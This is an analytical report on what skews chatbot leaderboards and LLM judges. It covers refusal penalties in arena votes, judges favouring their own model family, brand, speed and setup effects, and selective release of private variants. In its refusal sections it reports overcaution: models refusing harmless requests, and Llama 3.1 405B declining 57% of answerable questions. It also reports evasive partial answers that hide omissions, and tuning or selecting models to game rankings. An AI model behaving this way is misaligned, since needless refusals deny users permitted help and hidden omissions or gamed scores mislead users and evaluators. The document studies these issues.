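On this measure, GPT-4o as a judge rates ethical refusals 12 points higher than users do, and Llama rates them 6 points higher. Neither judge rates technical refusals higher than users do, and Llama rates them lower, so the difference isn't simply a general leniency toward unhelpful answers. Users prefer technical refusals to ethical ones, while both judges prefer ethical refusals.

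Three extra ethical refusals per 100 prompts would lower a model's rating by about 5 points when users judge, 3 to 4 when Llama judges and 2 when GPT-4o judges. A cautious model should therefore do slightly better on a test with one of these AI judges than in an arena. Pasch thinks the judges' own safety training makes them favour refusals that cite safety, which is plausible but untested. Comparing judges built from the same base model with and without that training would test this. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

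A model acting as a judge can also refuse to give a verdict. Lipphardt et al. (2026) studied how heavily companies moderate their models' answers, using GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. According to Lantern's summary, the researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, which blocked every request on safety grounds. If a tester's software silently skips such cases, the win rate covers only the prompts the judge accepted, where refusals matter least. Reporting the number of missing verdicts would reveal the problem.

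### Explanations, redirection and partial answers

A bare refusal and a careful one can have quite different effects on a reader. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight replies each. Each participant received a question and a reason for asking it, which could be harmless or malicious. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The reply took one of five forms:

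| Form | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and gives no reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and says why |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is declining |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

Participants rated full compliance highest and direct refusal lowest. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals came third, slightly ahead of redirection. Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference, so those playing someone with bad intentions also preferred to get what they asked for. Because participants were role-playing and rated one reply at a time, the ranking of the five forms may not carry over exactly to head-to-head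 votes.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the five forms with five reward models and GPT-4o. These models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. A developer who trains a model on such scores may therefore teach it the style of refusal that people dislike most.

Partial compliance has a drawback that the ratings don't measure. The reader isn't told that the model has left something out, and may mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best one available. With an explained refusal, the reader at least knows what is missing.

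Among ethical refusals in the arena votes, Pasch also found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in the win rate, and closer similarity to the prompt's wording with a rise of 1.6 points. The figure for length probably overstates what a developer could gain by rewording. Refusals are usually short, and the regression's error margins suggest that their length varies only about a fifth as much as that of the answers they compete against. A typical difference in length between two refusals would then correspond to about 2 points in the win rate. For technical refusals, length had no clear effect.

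### False answers rated above refusals

Voters may also prefer a wrong answer to an admission that the model can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies included correct answers and hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and most participants also saw two or four refusals. In basic refusals, the system said only that it was unable to answer. In explained ones, it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

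People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals. The averages on a five-point scale were about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, judging from the gaps the study reports. Participants had some doubts about the hallucinations, rating them 0.8 points less accurate than the correct answers, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare:

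| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction, unexplained | Satisfaction, explained |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The gain from an explanation was clear with two refusals, but with four it was small enough to be due to chance. Even the better figure, 1.91, is far below the average for a false answer. Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

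A model that declines only the questions it would have got wrong makes fewer mistakes than one that guesses, but these ratings suggest that users would like it less. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction with single replies, so their study doesn't give a win rate, but the result is consistent with the poor performance of technical refusals in arena votes.

Arena's optional factuality ranking would offset some of this penalty, since a bare refusal makes no claims to check.

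### RAW: the same prompt, refused and answered

Refusals cluster on particular prompts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the prompt. Someone who types an obscene request as a test may leave after one reply whether or not the model refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this by using the randomness in language models' output, since a model given the same prompt twice may refuse once and comply once. In one pair from the study, two people sent Vicuna-13B an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

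Kireyev collected such cases from public logs of conversations with 15 models. For each conversation, another language model labelled whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. The main estimate uses all the risky conversations and adjusts for the content of the prompt and a moderation score. A second estimate uses only closely matched pairs. Four of the models appear in two sets of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and conversation set. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

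A refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13, and had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a set chosen to contain more risky prompts, so the size of the drop depends on the users as well as the model.

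Adjusting for the prompt made a large difference for some models. Users whose requests Koala-13B refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users before the adjustment and 3 points less likely after it, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Arena votes are less exposed to error from differences between prompts, because both models in a battle answer the same one.

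Users may continue a conversation to argue with an answer they disliked, or leave because they are satisfied, so continuation doesn't reliably show whether they liked the answer. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, refusals raised continuation by an estimated 8 points, with a very wide margin of error. In the same set, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. RAW therefore can't provide a number for a Bradley–Terry fit.

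An arena could apply the same idea to votes by finding near-identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then comparing how often it won when it refused and when it answered. This works only if the model is inconsistent. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few answers for a precise estimate. The length regression has the same weakness when a model's answers are always long.

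The method also assumes that nothing else about the prompt affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev estimates that in six of the 13 cases, a hidden influence would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, while a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

### When a refusal is the right answer

Someone who asks for a joke about accountants and gets a lecture has good reason to vote for the other model. The refusal is a fault in the answer, so correcting for it would hide something a buyer needs to know. Since 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to unflagged prompts, a good part of the penalty in arena votes may be deserved.

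A user who asks for a convincing phishing email is a poor judge of whether the model should have complied, because the people the email would harm don't vote. For a bank choosing a chatbot, the refusal is the better answer, but a ranking based on user votes treats it as the worse one.

For factual questions, the right verdict on a refusal depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Declining is better than inventing a drug dose, but worse than giving the correct one. Excessive caution is common enough to matter. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false statements on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

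A refusal is most clearly a nuisance when the ranking is meant to measure something else, such as prose style, or when the buyer's version of the model will refuse at a different rate from the version tested. Lipphardt et al. found that companies' chat websites moderate answers more strictly than their programming interfaces, so the refusals in a test may not match those a customer will see.

A tester can give an LLM judge written rules for when a system should refuse. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen 3 judges a rubric that defines a correct refusal and also penalises refusing harmless requests. On safety questions with known better answers, the rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84% to 95%, while telling it to reason first gave only 88%. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly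 worse with the rubric, so a judge must be capable enough to apply it. Someone also has to choose the rubric's refusal policy, and two companies could reasonably choose differently.

### Three ways to handle refusals in a ranking

The published descriptions of the adjustments at Arena, SEAL Showdown and Compar:IA include length, formatting and some features of the setup, but not refusals. It is unclear whether any public leaderboard currently offers a separate ranking that excludes refusals.

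Style control probably removes part of the penalty for refusing by accident, because refusals are short. If a refusal has 40 tokens and the other answer has 400, Arena's formula gives a relative length of −0.82. If the standard deviation were 0.35, this would be 2.3 standard deviations, and by the 2024 length coefficient, length would account for about 100 rating points of the refusal's disadvantage. An ethical refusal's 28.5% score corresponds to a disadvantage of about 160 points, so style control would remove more than half of it.

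Conversely, if short refusals lose because they are refusals, a regression without a refusal term will count some of those losses as an effect of length and overestimate that effect for every other answer. This bias can't explain the whole length effect, because Pasch's regression controls for refusals and one standard deviation of extra length is still associated with a win rate 8 percentage points higher.

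**A refusal term** would separate the two effects. With R equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the fit would be:

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + ρ × (R of A − R of B) + style terms

Here ρ is the effect of refusing, which would be negative. If both models refuse, the term is zero. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted Arena votes with a related statistical model that also includes users' decisions to send risky prompts. They found that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

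A single refusal term has the same value for every refusal, so it treats a refusal that lectures the user about accountants the same as a refusal to write a phishing email. The adjusted strength estimates would count both as neutral, although the first should lose the comparison and the second should win. Using separate terms for prompts flagged as harmful and for unflagged prompts would help if the flags are accurate.

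Dropping battles that contain a refusal is simpler, but it rewards a model for avoiding questions. Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles on 90 prompts and 30% on 10 obscure ones. If it answers everything, its win rate is 48%. If it refuses the 10 obscure prompts and the site drops those battles, its win rate rises to 50% and its rating by 14 points, although its answers are no better. Using a refusal term can cause the same error, because it means assuming that the model would have done as well on those 10 prompts as on the rest.

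A site can avoid this by choosing which prompts to exclude before it sees the answers. It could drop every prompt that a moderation service flags, whether or not a model refused. But this filter would have missed 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data.

**Separate reporting** leaves the main ranking unchanged and publishes each model's refusal rates on flagged and unflagged prompts beside it. Readers could then distinguish a model that refuses many harmless requests from one that refuses only dangerous ones, even if their ratings were equal. A school and a novelist could weigh the two rates differently. This is the best of the three options for most readers, because neither of the others separates justified refusals from needless ones.

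All three depend on detecting refusals, and vague answers are hard to detect. Pasch took the classifier's training answers from battles that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Partially compliant answers lack such phrases, so the classifier would probably count them as ordinary answers. A developer could then lower a model's published refusal rate by making the model evasive instead of more helpful. To catch this, people or a capable judge would have to check whether each answer does what the user asked.

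## Judge family, brand, speed and test setup

A program can count or label length, layout and refusals in the text of an answer. Votes also depend on factors outside the text, such as which company built the judge, whether a voter knows which system wrote the answer, how long the answer took to appear and how the tester ran the model.

### Judges and their relatives

Same-family bias is an LLM judge's preference for answers from models of its own developer or family. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence that LLM judges could recognise their own text and favoured it, on tasks such as summarising news. However, a judge may prefer its own answers because they really are the best ones.

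*Who Judges Matters* shows how easily a judge's bias can be confused with differences in answer quality. Four families of open models judged one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins and the other families' answers 46.0% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others' 50.1%. Because of the difference in quality, the Qwen judge's 16-point gap may overstate its bias, and the Yi judge's near-zero gap may understate its bias.

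A fairer comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, and each scored 7.6 points higher with its own family's judge. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama gained 3.4.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applied the same idea to newer judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which.

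| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven judges | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

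All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The figure for Claude Opus 5 may understate its bias, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, leaving room for a difference of only about one place.

Judges also favoured answers from the other model in their family. They placed the answers of their family's two models 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. If judges had favoured only their own answers, including the other model's would have roughly halved the average. Together, the two averages imply a gain of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for those of the other model in its family.

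#### Names and familiar text

Hiding the models' names from an LLM judge does little to reduce this bias. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* labelled every answer to 200 of the questions with the name of the model that wrote it, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

Familiar wording is a more likely cause of the same-family effect. *Who Judges Matters* measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges gave the next token a typical probability of about 50% in their own family's answers and 25% in other families' answers. Adding predictability to the fit cut the same-family effect from about 52 rating points to 20. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to that judge.

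#### Tests that disagree

Other studies have found weaker effects, effects in both directions, or none. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families' answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings from the judges' ratings of the same answers and found no family effect for any of the three models that wrote the answers.

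Human ratings matter because *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares each judge only with other LLMs, and its review by doctors is incomplete. If seven judges underrate an answer, the eighth will look biased for rating it correctly. *Who Judges Matters* checked its result against human verdicts on 248 pairs, and the same-family effect hardly changed (0.37 in log-odds before, 0.38 after). But the two people whose labels it used agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they saw, so the check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

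A tester therefore can't assume they know whether a given judge favours models from its own family, or how strongly. The safest course is to measure the bias on the answers being compared, by checking the judge's verdicts against some human ones.

### The 0.411 estimate for GPT-4

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated how strongly GPT-4 favors its own family when judging. They refitted the MT-Bench verdicts with terms for position, length and family, and the family term was 0.411 in log-odds. This equals 71 rating points, enough for an OpenAI model to win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good rival. In the same fit, one standard deviation of extra length added only 28 points.

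This estimate calls for caution because it has no confidence interval, although the length estimate has one. Katoch and colleagues also name GPT-4 as the only judge but report how position bias varies "across judges", which implies there were more.

If GPT-4 was the only judge, the votes can't determine the family effect. Whether a model comes from OpenAI is the same in every vote, so any bonus for being an OpenAI model could equally be extra quality, like the bonus for long answers in the example of two explanations for the same 62%. The fit would still produce an estimate, because its penalty on large estimates favours one of the explanations. GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in MT-Bench, so the fit could easily attribute part of GPT-4's lead to favouritism.

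The direction of the correction is also puzzling. Removing a bonus for OpenAI's models should lower their scores, but according to the caption of the paper's main figure, models affiliated with the provider had the largest upward corrections. Until someone explains this, 0.411 is a rough indication at best.

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. With a bias of that size, a Claude model as good as the baseline would win 40% of the prompts, while an equally good OpenAI model would win 50%. The length-controlled win rate would keep this whole difference, because AlpacaEval's regression has no term for model family.

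### Why two families are not enough

Adding a second judge from a rival company doesn't always solve the problem of family bias. Liu and colleagues' OSCAR model includes a family effect for each judge, but they prove that this effect cannot be separated from quality when all the models and judges come from two families.

Suppose companies X and Y each have one model and one judge, and each judge picks its own company's model 60% of the time. The judges are otherwise equally sensitive to quality. At least three explanations fit:

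| Explanation | X's lead in quality (log-odds) | Bias of X's judge | Bias of Y's judge | How often an outside judge picks X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The models are equal | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 50% |
| X is better | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 | 60% |
| Y is better | −0.41 | 0.81 | 0 | 40% |

The verdicts show that the two judges' biases add up to 0.81, but not how much each judge contributes, and which model is better depends on that split. Assuming that the judges are equally biased would tell us which model is better, but nothing in the verdicts supports that assumption.

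A judge from a third company can settle it with evidence, as the last column shows, because it isn't related to either system being compared. Its training must also be independent, since a judge from another company might still find X's style familiar if it was trained largely on X's answers.

#### Mixed panels

A tester can also average the verdicts of a panel of judges from several families. If X and Y each have one judge from their own family on the panel and the two biases are about equal, they roughly cancel. If only X has one, the bias remains. For example, if one judge out of three favours X by 6.7 percentage points, the average gain in *Who Judges Matters*, X's average win rate rises by 2.2 points, or about 16 rating points. Small companies that don't make popular judges would be at a disadvantage in most of their comparisons.

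*Who Judges Matters* found that panels with one judge related to one contestant disagreed with a balanced panel of four on 18.5% of pairs. Family bias doesn't explain all of that, since any change of judges alters some close results. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

One remedy is to exclude from each comparison any judge related to either contestant. Different pairs then have different judges, so the fit should also allow for each judge's position bias and sensitivity. Larger panels help less than their size suggests, because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 study of this problem by Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

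### Voters who know the name

Arena's voters are people, so they don't belong to any model family, but they may well have a favourite company. Arena hides the models' names, and the simplest way for voters to get around this is to ask a model its name.

To filter out such identity leaks, which affect less than 4% of votes, Arena looks for users who directly try to find out which model is answering, for example by typing "What is your name?", and discards those conversations and any associated with them. In January 2026, Arena rebuilt its data pipeline and began applying this and other filters more consistently, but it didn't say whether the share of affected votes had changed.

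Even 4% of votes could matter at the top of the ranking. Suppose 4% of a famous model's votes came from people who knew its name, and this knowledge raised their rate of picking it from 50% to 75%. The model's overall win rate would rise by one percentage point, or about seven rating points, which equals the gap between first and second place on 22 November 2026.

As described, the filter looks for questions about identity, so it wouldn't catch a model that gives its name without being asked. Arena's early keyword filter was designed to catch such cases, but it is unclear whether Arena still uses it. Neither filter can hide a recognisable style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker can identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote a reply. A casual visitor will do much worse, but the result shows that the text alone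 contains enough clues to identify the model.

Blinding is weaker on SEAL Showdown because one of the two answers comes from the model the user was already talking to. Scale AI hides both names during the comparison, but the user may recognise that model's style from earlier in the chat. The fit includes a term for the model already in use, which should correct for the average advantage of familiarity. If one company's users are more loyal than other users, a single term will correct too little for that company's models and too much for the others.

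Arena has some of the data needed to estimate how much brand matters, because in its Side by Side mode users pick two models by name. Arena excludes these votes from the ranking but keeps them for research. A model that did better in this mode than in anonymous battles might be benefiting from its name. However, people who choose to compare two particular models may have different tastes and questions from everyone else. A cleaner test would show the names in a small random share of ordinary battles and leave those votes out of the ranking.

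### Waiting time

One might expect voters to punish a slow model. Scale AI found the opposite on SEAL Showdown, where both answers appear on the screen as the models write them. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI gives no figure in rating points, but it did publish what the loading-time control does to the ranking:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | All controls |
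|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 |

"Thinking" versions, which are slower because they write out private reasoning before answering, lose the most from this control. Scale AI suggests that users unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but accepts that something it didn't measure may explain the pattern.

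Longer answers take longer to load, so a fit that includes loading time but not length will attribute some of the appeal of length to loading time. Arena's list coefficient rose in the same way when length was left out. The two effects aren't identical, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes long answers quickly, so it falls five places with the length control but rises two with the loading-time control.

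Impatient users may also be missing from the data. Someone who closes the page while a slow model is working doesn't vote against it, so the votes could overstate how much people like slow models.

It isn't obvious that a ranking should correct for waiting time in this direction. If slow answers win because the model reasoned for longer and got more right, the control removes a real difference in quality from the ranking. On the final list, with all controls applied, the thinking versions of three Claude models rated between 26 and 42 points below the ordinary versions. Scale AI found that thinking helped on harder prompts, but most of its prompts were fairly easy.

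A site could directly measure the effect of waiting by randomly choosing one of the two answers and delaying it for a few seconds. The text would stay the same, so any change in the win rate would come from the delay. LLM judges receive both answers as finished text, so waiting time can't influence them.

### The same model in a different setup

A leaderboard ranks each model together with its settings, instructions and tools, and the servers it runs on. Changing any of these can change the answers.

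**Reasoning effort.** Users can choose how much private reasoning many models do, and Arena usually puts the level in the entry's name. Claude Opus 5 has separate "high" and "max" entries in the text ranking, and in July 2026 Arena renamed Kimi K3 on the Agent leaderboard to show that it had run at the maximum level. But the text ranking still compares models run at different levels. The five entries added on 25 September 2026 included GPT-6 Sol at "max", Grok 4.7 at "xhigh" and Claude Opus 5.5 at "high". A gap between them may come from the models or from the settings, and even two companies' "high" settings may not allow the same amount of reasoning.

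A **harness** is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and selects its next input. In July 2026, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding ranking twice, first in the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and three weeks later without the Codex label.

If a model wins 60% of its coding battles inside its own developer's harness but only 50% inside a standard one, the developer's harness alone adds about 70 rating points. Someone comparing two models would want both to use the standard harness, but the 60% figure is more relevant to someone who plans to use the developer's software.

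**Tools.** A model that can search the web is in effect a different product from one that can't. Arena gives search versions their own entries, mostly on its Search leaderboard, and labels one image model's entry "web-search".

**Hosting.** The same model can behave differently on two companies' servers, perhaps because they use different settings or compress the model to save money. Arena tested the image model Seedream 4 through both the hosting company fal.ai and the model's developer, ByteDance, and listed the versions as distinct models. For NVIDIA's Cosmos3 image model, Arena instead replaced the fal.ai scores in August 2026 with scores from the model's native endpoint, so the older results no longer appear under that name.

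When Arena briefly serves one model from two endpoints, the model can accidentally be matched against itself. These battles are an ideal test of hosting, because any consistent lead for one endpoint would have to come from the hosting. Arena has filtered them out since October 2025. They are very rare and may be too few to show anything, but a site could create more on purpose to check its hosts.

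A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026 version) says that a model's provider "may choose a system prompt for configuration". Arena's later version omits this sentence and doesn't say whether the practice has ended. A provider could use a system prompt to ask for longer, warmer or more neatly formatted answers, and style control would only partly correct for this.

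### Corrections, labels and gaps

The two arenas that document these influences most fully treat them differently:

| Influence | Arena | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Model or company already in the chat | Corrects for the company, in converted chats | Corrects for the model |
| Users who ask for a model's name | Removes the votes | Describes no filter |
| Recognisable style | No direct correction | No direct correction |
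| Waiting time | No correction | Corrects |
| Reasoning effort | Usually labels | Labels |
| Search tools and harness | Labels | Describes neither |
| Hosting provider | Labels some cases | No label |
| System prompt | No label | No label |

Labeling most parts of the setup is more useful than correcting for them. Customers also have to choose a reasoning level and a harness, so they can look for the entry closest to what they plan to use. An adjusted score would describe an average setup that nobody runs. A label isn't enough for the system prompt, because customers can't copy instructions they haven't seen. If a provider supplies a system prompt, publishing it beside the rating would let customers use it too, or at least see what the voters were responding to.

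## Which votes count, and how few of them decide the top places

Choosing which models to enter, which prompts to keep or whose votes to count can also move models up or down the ranking, even if every voter judges fairly.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how Chatbot Arena made these decisions. It combines several sources covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

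Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. A developer could enter an unreleased model under a code name, see how it did, and then release it or quietly drop it. In battles sampled from January to March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its variants just before it released Llama 4. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such pre-release tests, compared with more than 400 public models.

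In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denies any favouritism. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. Both sides agree that a developer could test many variants and release only one, but they disagree about how much a developer gains from this.

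### The best of several equal models

Suppose a developer enters four identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400. By chance, the copies score 1,393, 1,398, 1,402 and 1,407. Their average is correct, but the developer releases the fourth copy and gains seven points, the gap between first and second place on the text ranking of 22 November 2026.

The expected gain is the standard error of one copy's rating multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of copies. The factor is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. If opponents are evenly matched and a third of battles end in ties, the standard error is about 5.2 points after 3,000 votes. The table gives the expected gain in rating points.

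| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 12 | 6 |

LMArena's own simulation gave almost the same result, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points for 10.

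Even the smaller figure requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance alone would produce that much spread if each variant had only about 110 votes. With more votes, some of the 50 points must come from real differences between the variants. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that those differences should not count as bias, because helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

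The lucky part of the gain also fades as new votes arrive. If the 3,000 lucky votes stay in the fit and the released model collects 9,000 new ones, an 11-point advantage falls to about 3. LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that the site tests anonymously and the developer then releases, until the model has enough fresh votes.

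LMArena calls the 11-point boost minimal, which is true for most of the list, but it is larger than the gap between first and second place. The advantage is also largest on launch day, when a company is most likely to advertise its rank.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap, as LMArena pointed out. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference.

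Adding copies of a model can raise its ranking even when the copies are public. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated votes from Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026 and added public copies of existing models. One extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. This can happen because the ratings are close. When the paper appeared, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

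Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model, and the one it ranked first scores 1,393 while the other scores 1,407, both get 1,393. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, so submitting a second one brings almost no advantage. However, an unlucky score for one model can also lower the score of a good model ranked just below it.

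### Llama 4 Maverick

Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, because the new voters have the same tastes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but its entry in the arena was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, added the publicly available version to the arena and tightened its policies.

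This was the experimental version whose rating dropped when researchers corrected for tone, length and formatting. Tuning a chatbot to please people isn't cheating in itself, since many customers want a pleasant one. The more serious fault was that people could easily assume the rating applied to the model they could download.

### Unequal battles and retired models

The arena doesn't show every model equally often. Chen and colleagues note that it changes its sampling weights as models are added or removed. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

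Extra battles narrow the confidence interval around a model's rating and give the developer more of the users' prompts, but they don't by themselves raise the rating. To measure how useful those prompts are for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters and tested them on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to 500 arena prompts, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

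| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the gain is weak evidence about the arena itself. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect. Practising on a site's prompts is still likely to help with that site's voters, and the MMLU column shows no sign of a general improvement.

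The two sides also appeared to disagree about how much data open models receive, mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8%, when its own count was 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only their weights public, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's count.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models explicitly.

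The choice of baseline also affects how closely a single-baseline test's ranking matches Arena's. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the baseline and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat.

### A changing mix of prompts

A retired model's rating is based on the questions people asked while it was active. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles in other languages and 48% in English. It would win 50.9% of all battles with the 2023 mix and 53.2% with the 2025 mix, a gain of about 16 rating points with no change to the model. If it had retired in 2023, its rating would not include that gain.

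Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. They retired one model halfway through, just before the second kind of task became common, and the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four models stayed.

A site could reweight the votes so that each language or task kept a fixed share of the total. This would stop the drift, but a few votes in a rare language would carry a lot of weight and make the ratings noisier. Someone would also have to choose the shares. A French bank and a Korean school would want different ones, so separate rankings by language are often more useful.

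Repeated prompts also distort the mix. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that the arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the collection by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared word for word in January. If a developer trains on a puzzle that makes up 1% of battles, and its model then wins 90% of those battles instead of 50%, the model gains about 3 points. Repeats also make the intervals too narrow, because ten votes on one puzzle provide less information than votes on ten different questions.

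### Filters and converted chats

Arena regularly changes which votes count. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Careless voting can affect rankings. A study cited by Huang, Shen and colleagues found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move models by up to five places. But Arena's changelog doesn't define "anomalous", and a filter based on disagreement with the majority could also remove votes from honest people with unusual tastes.

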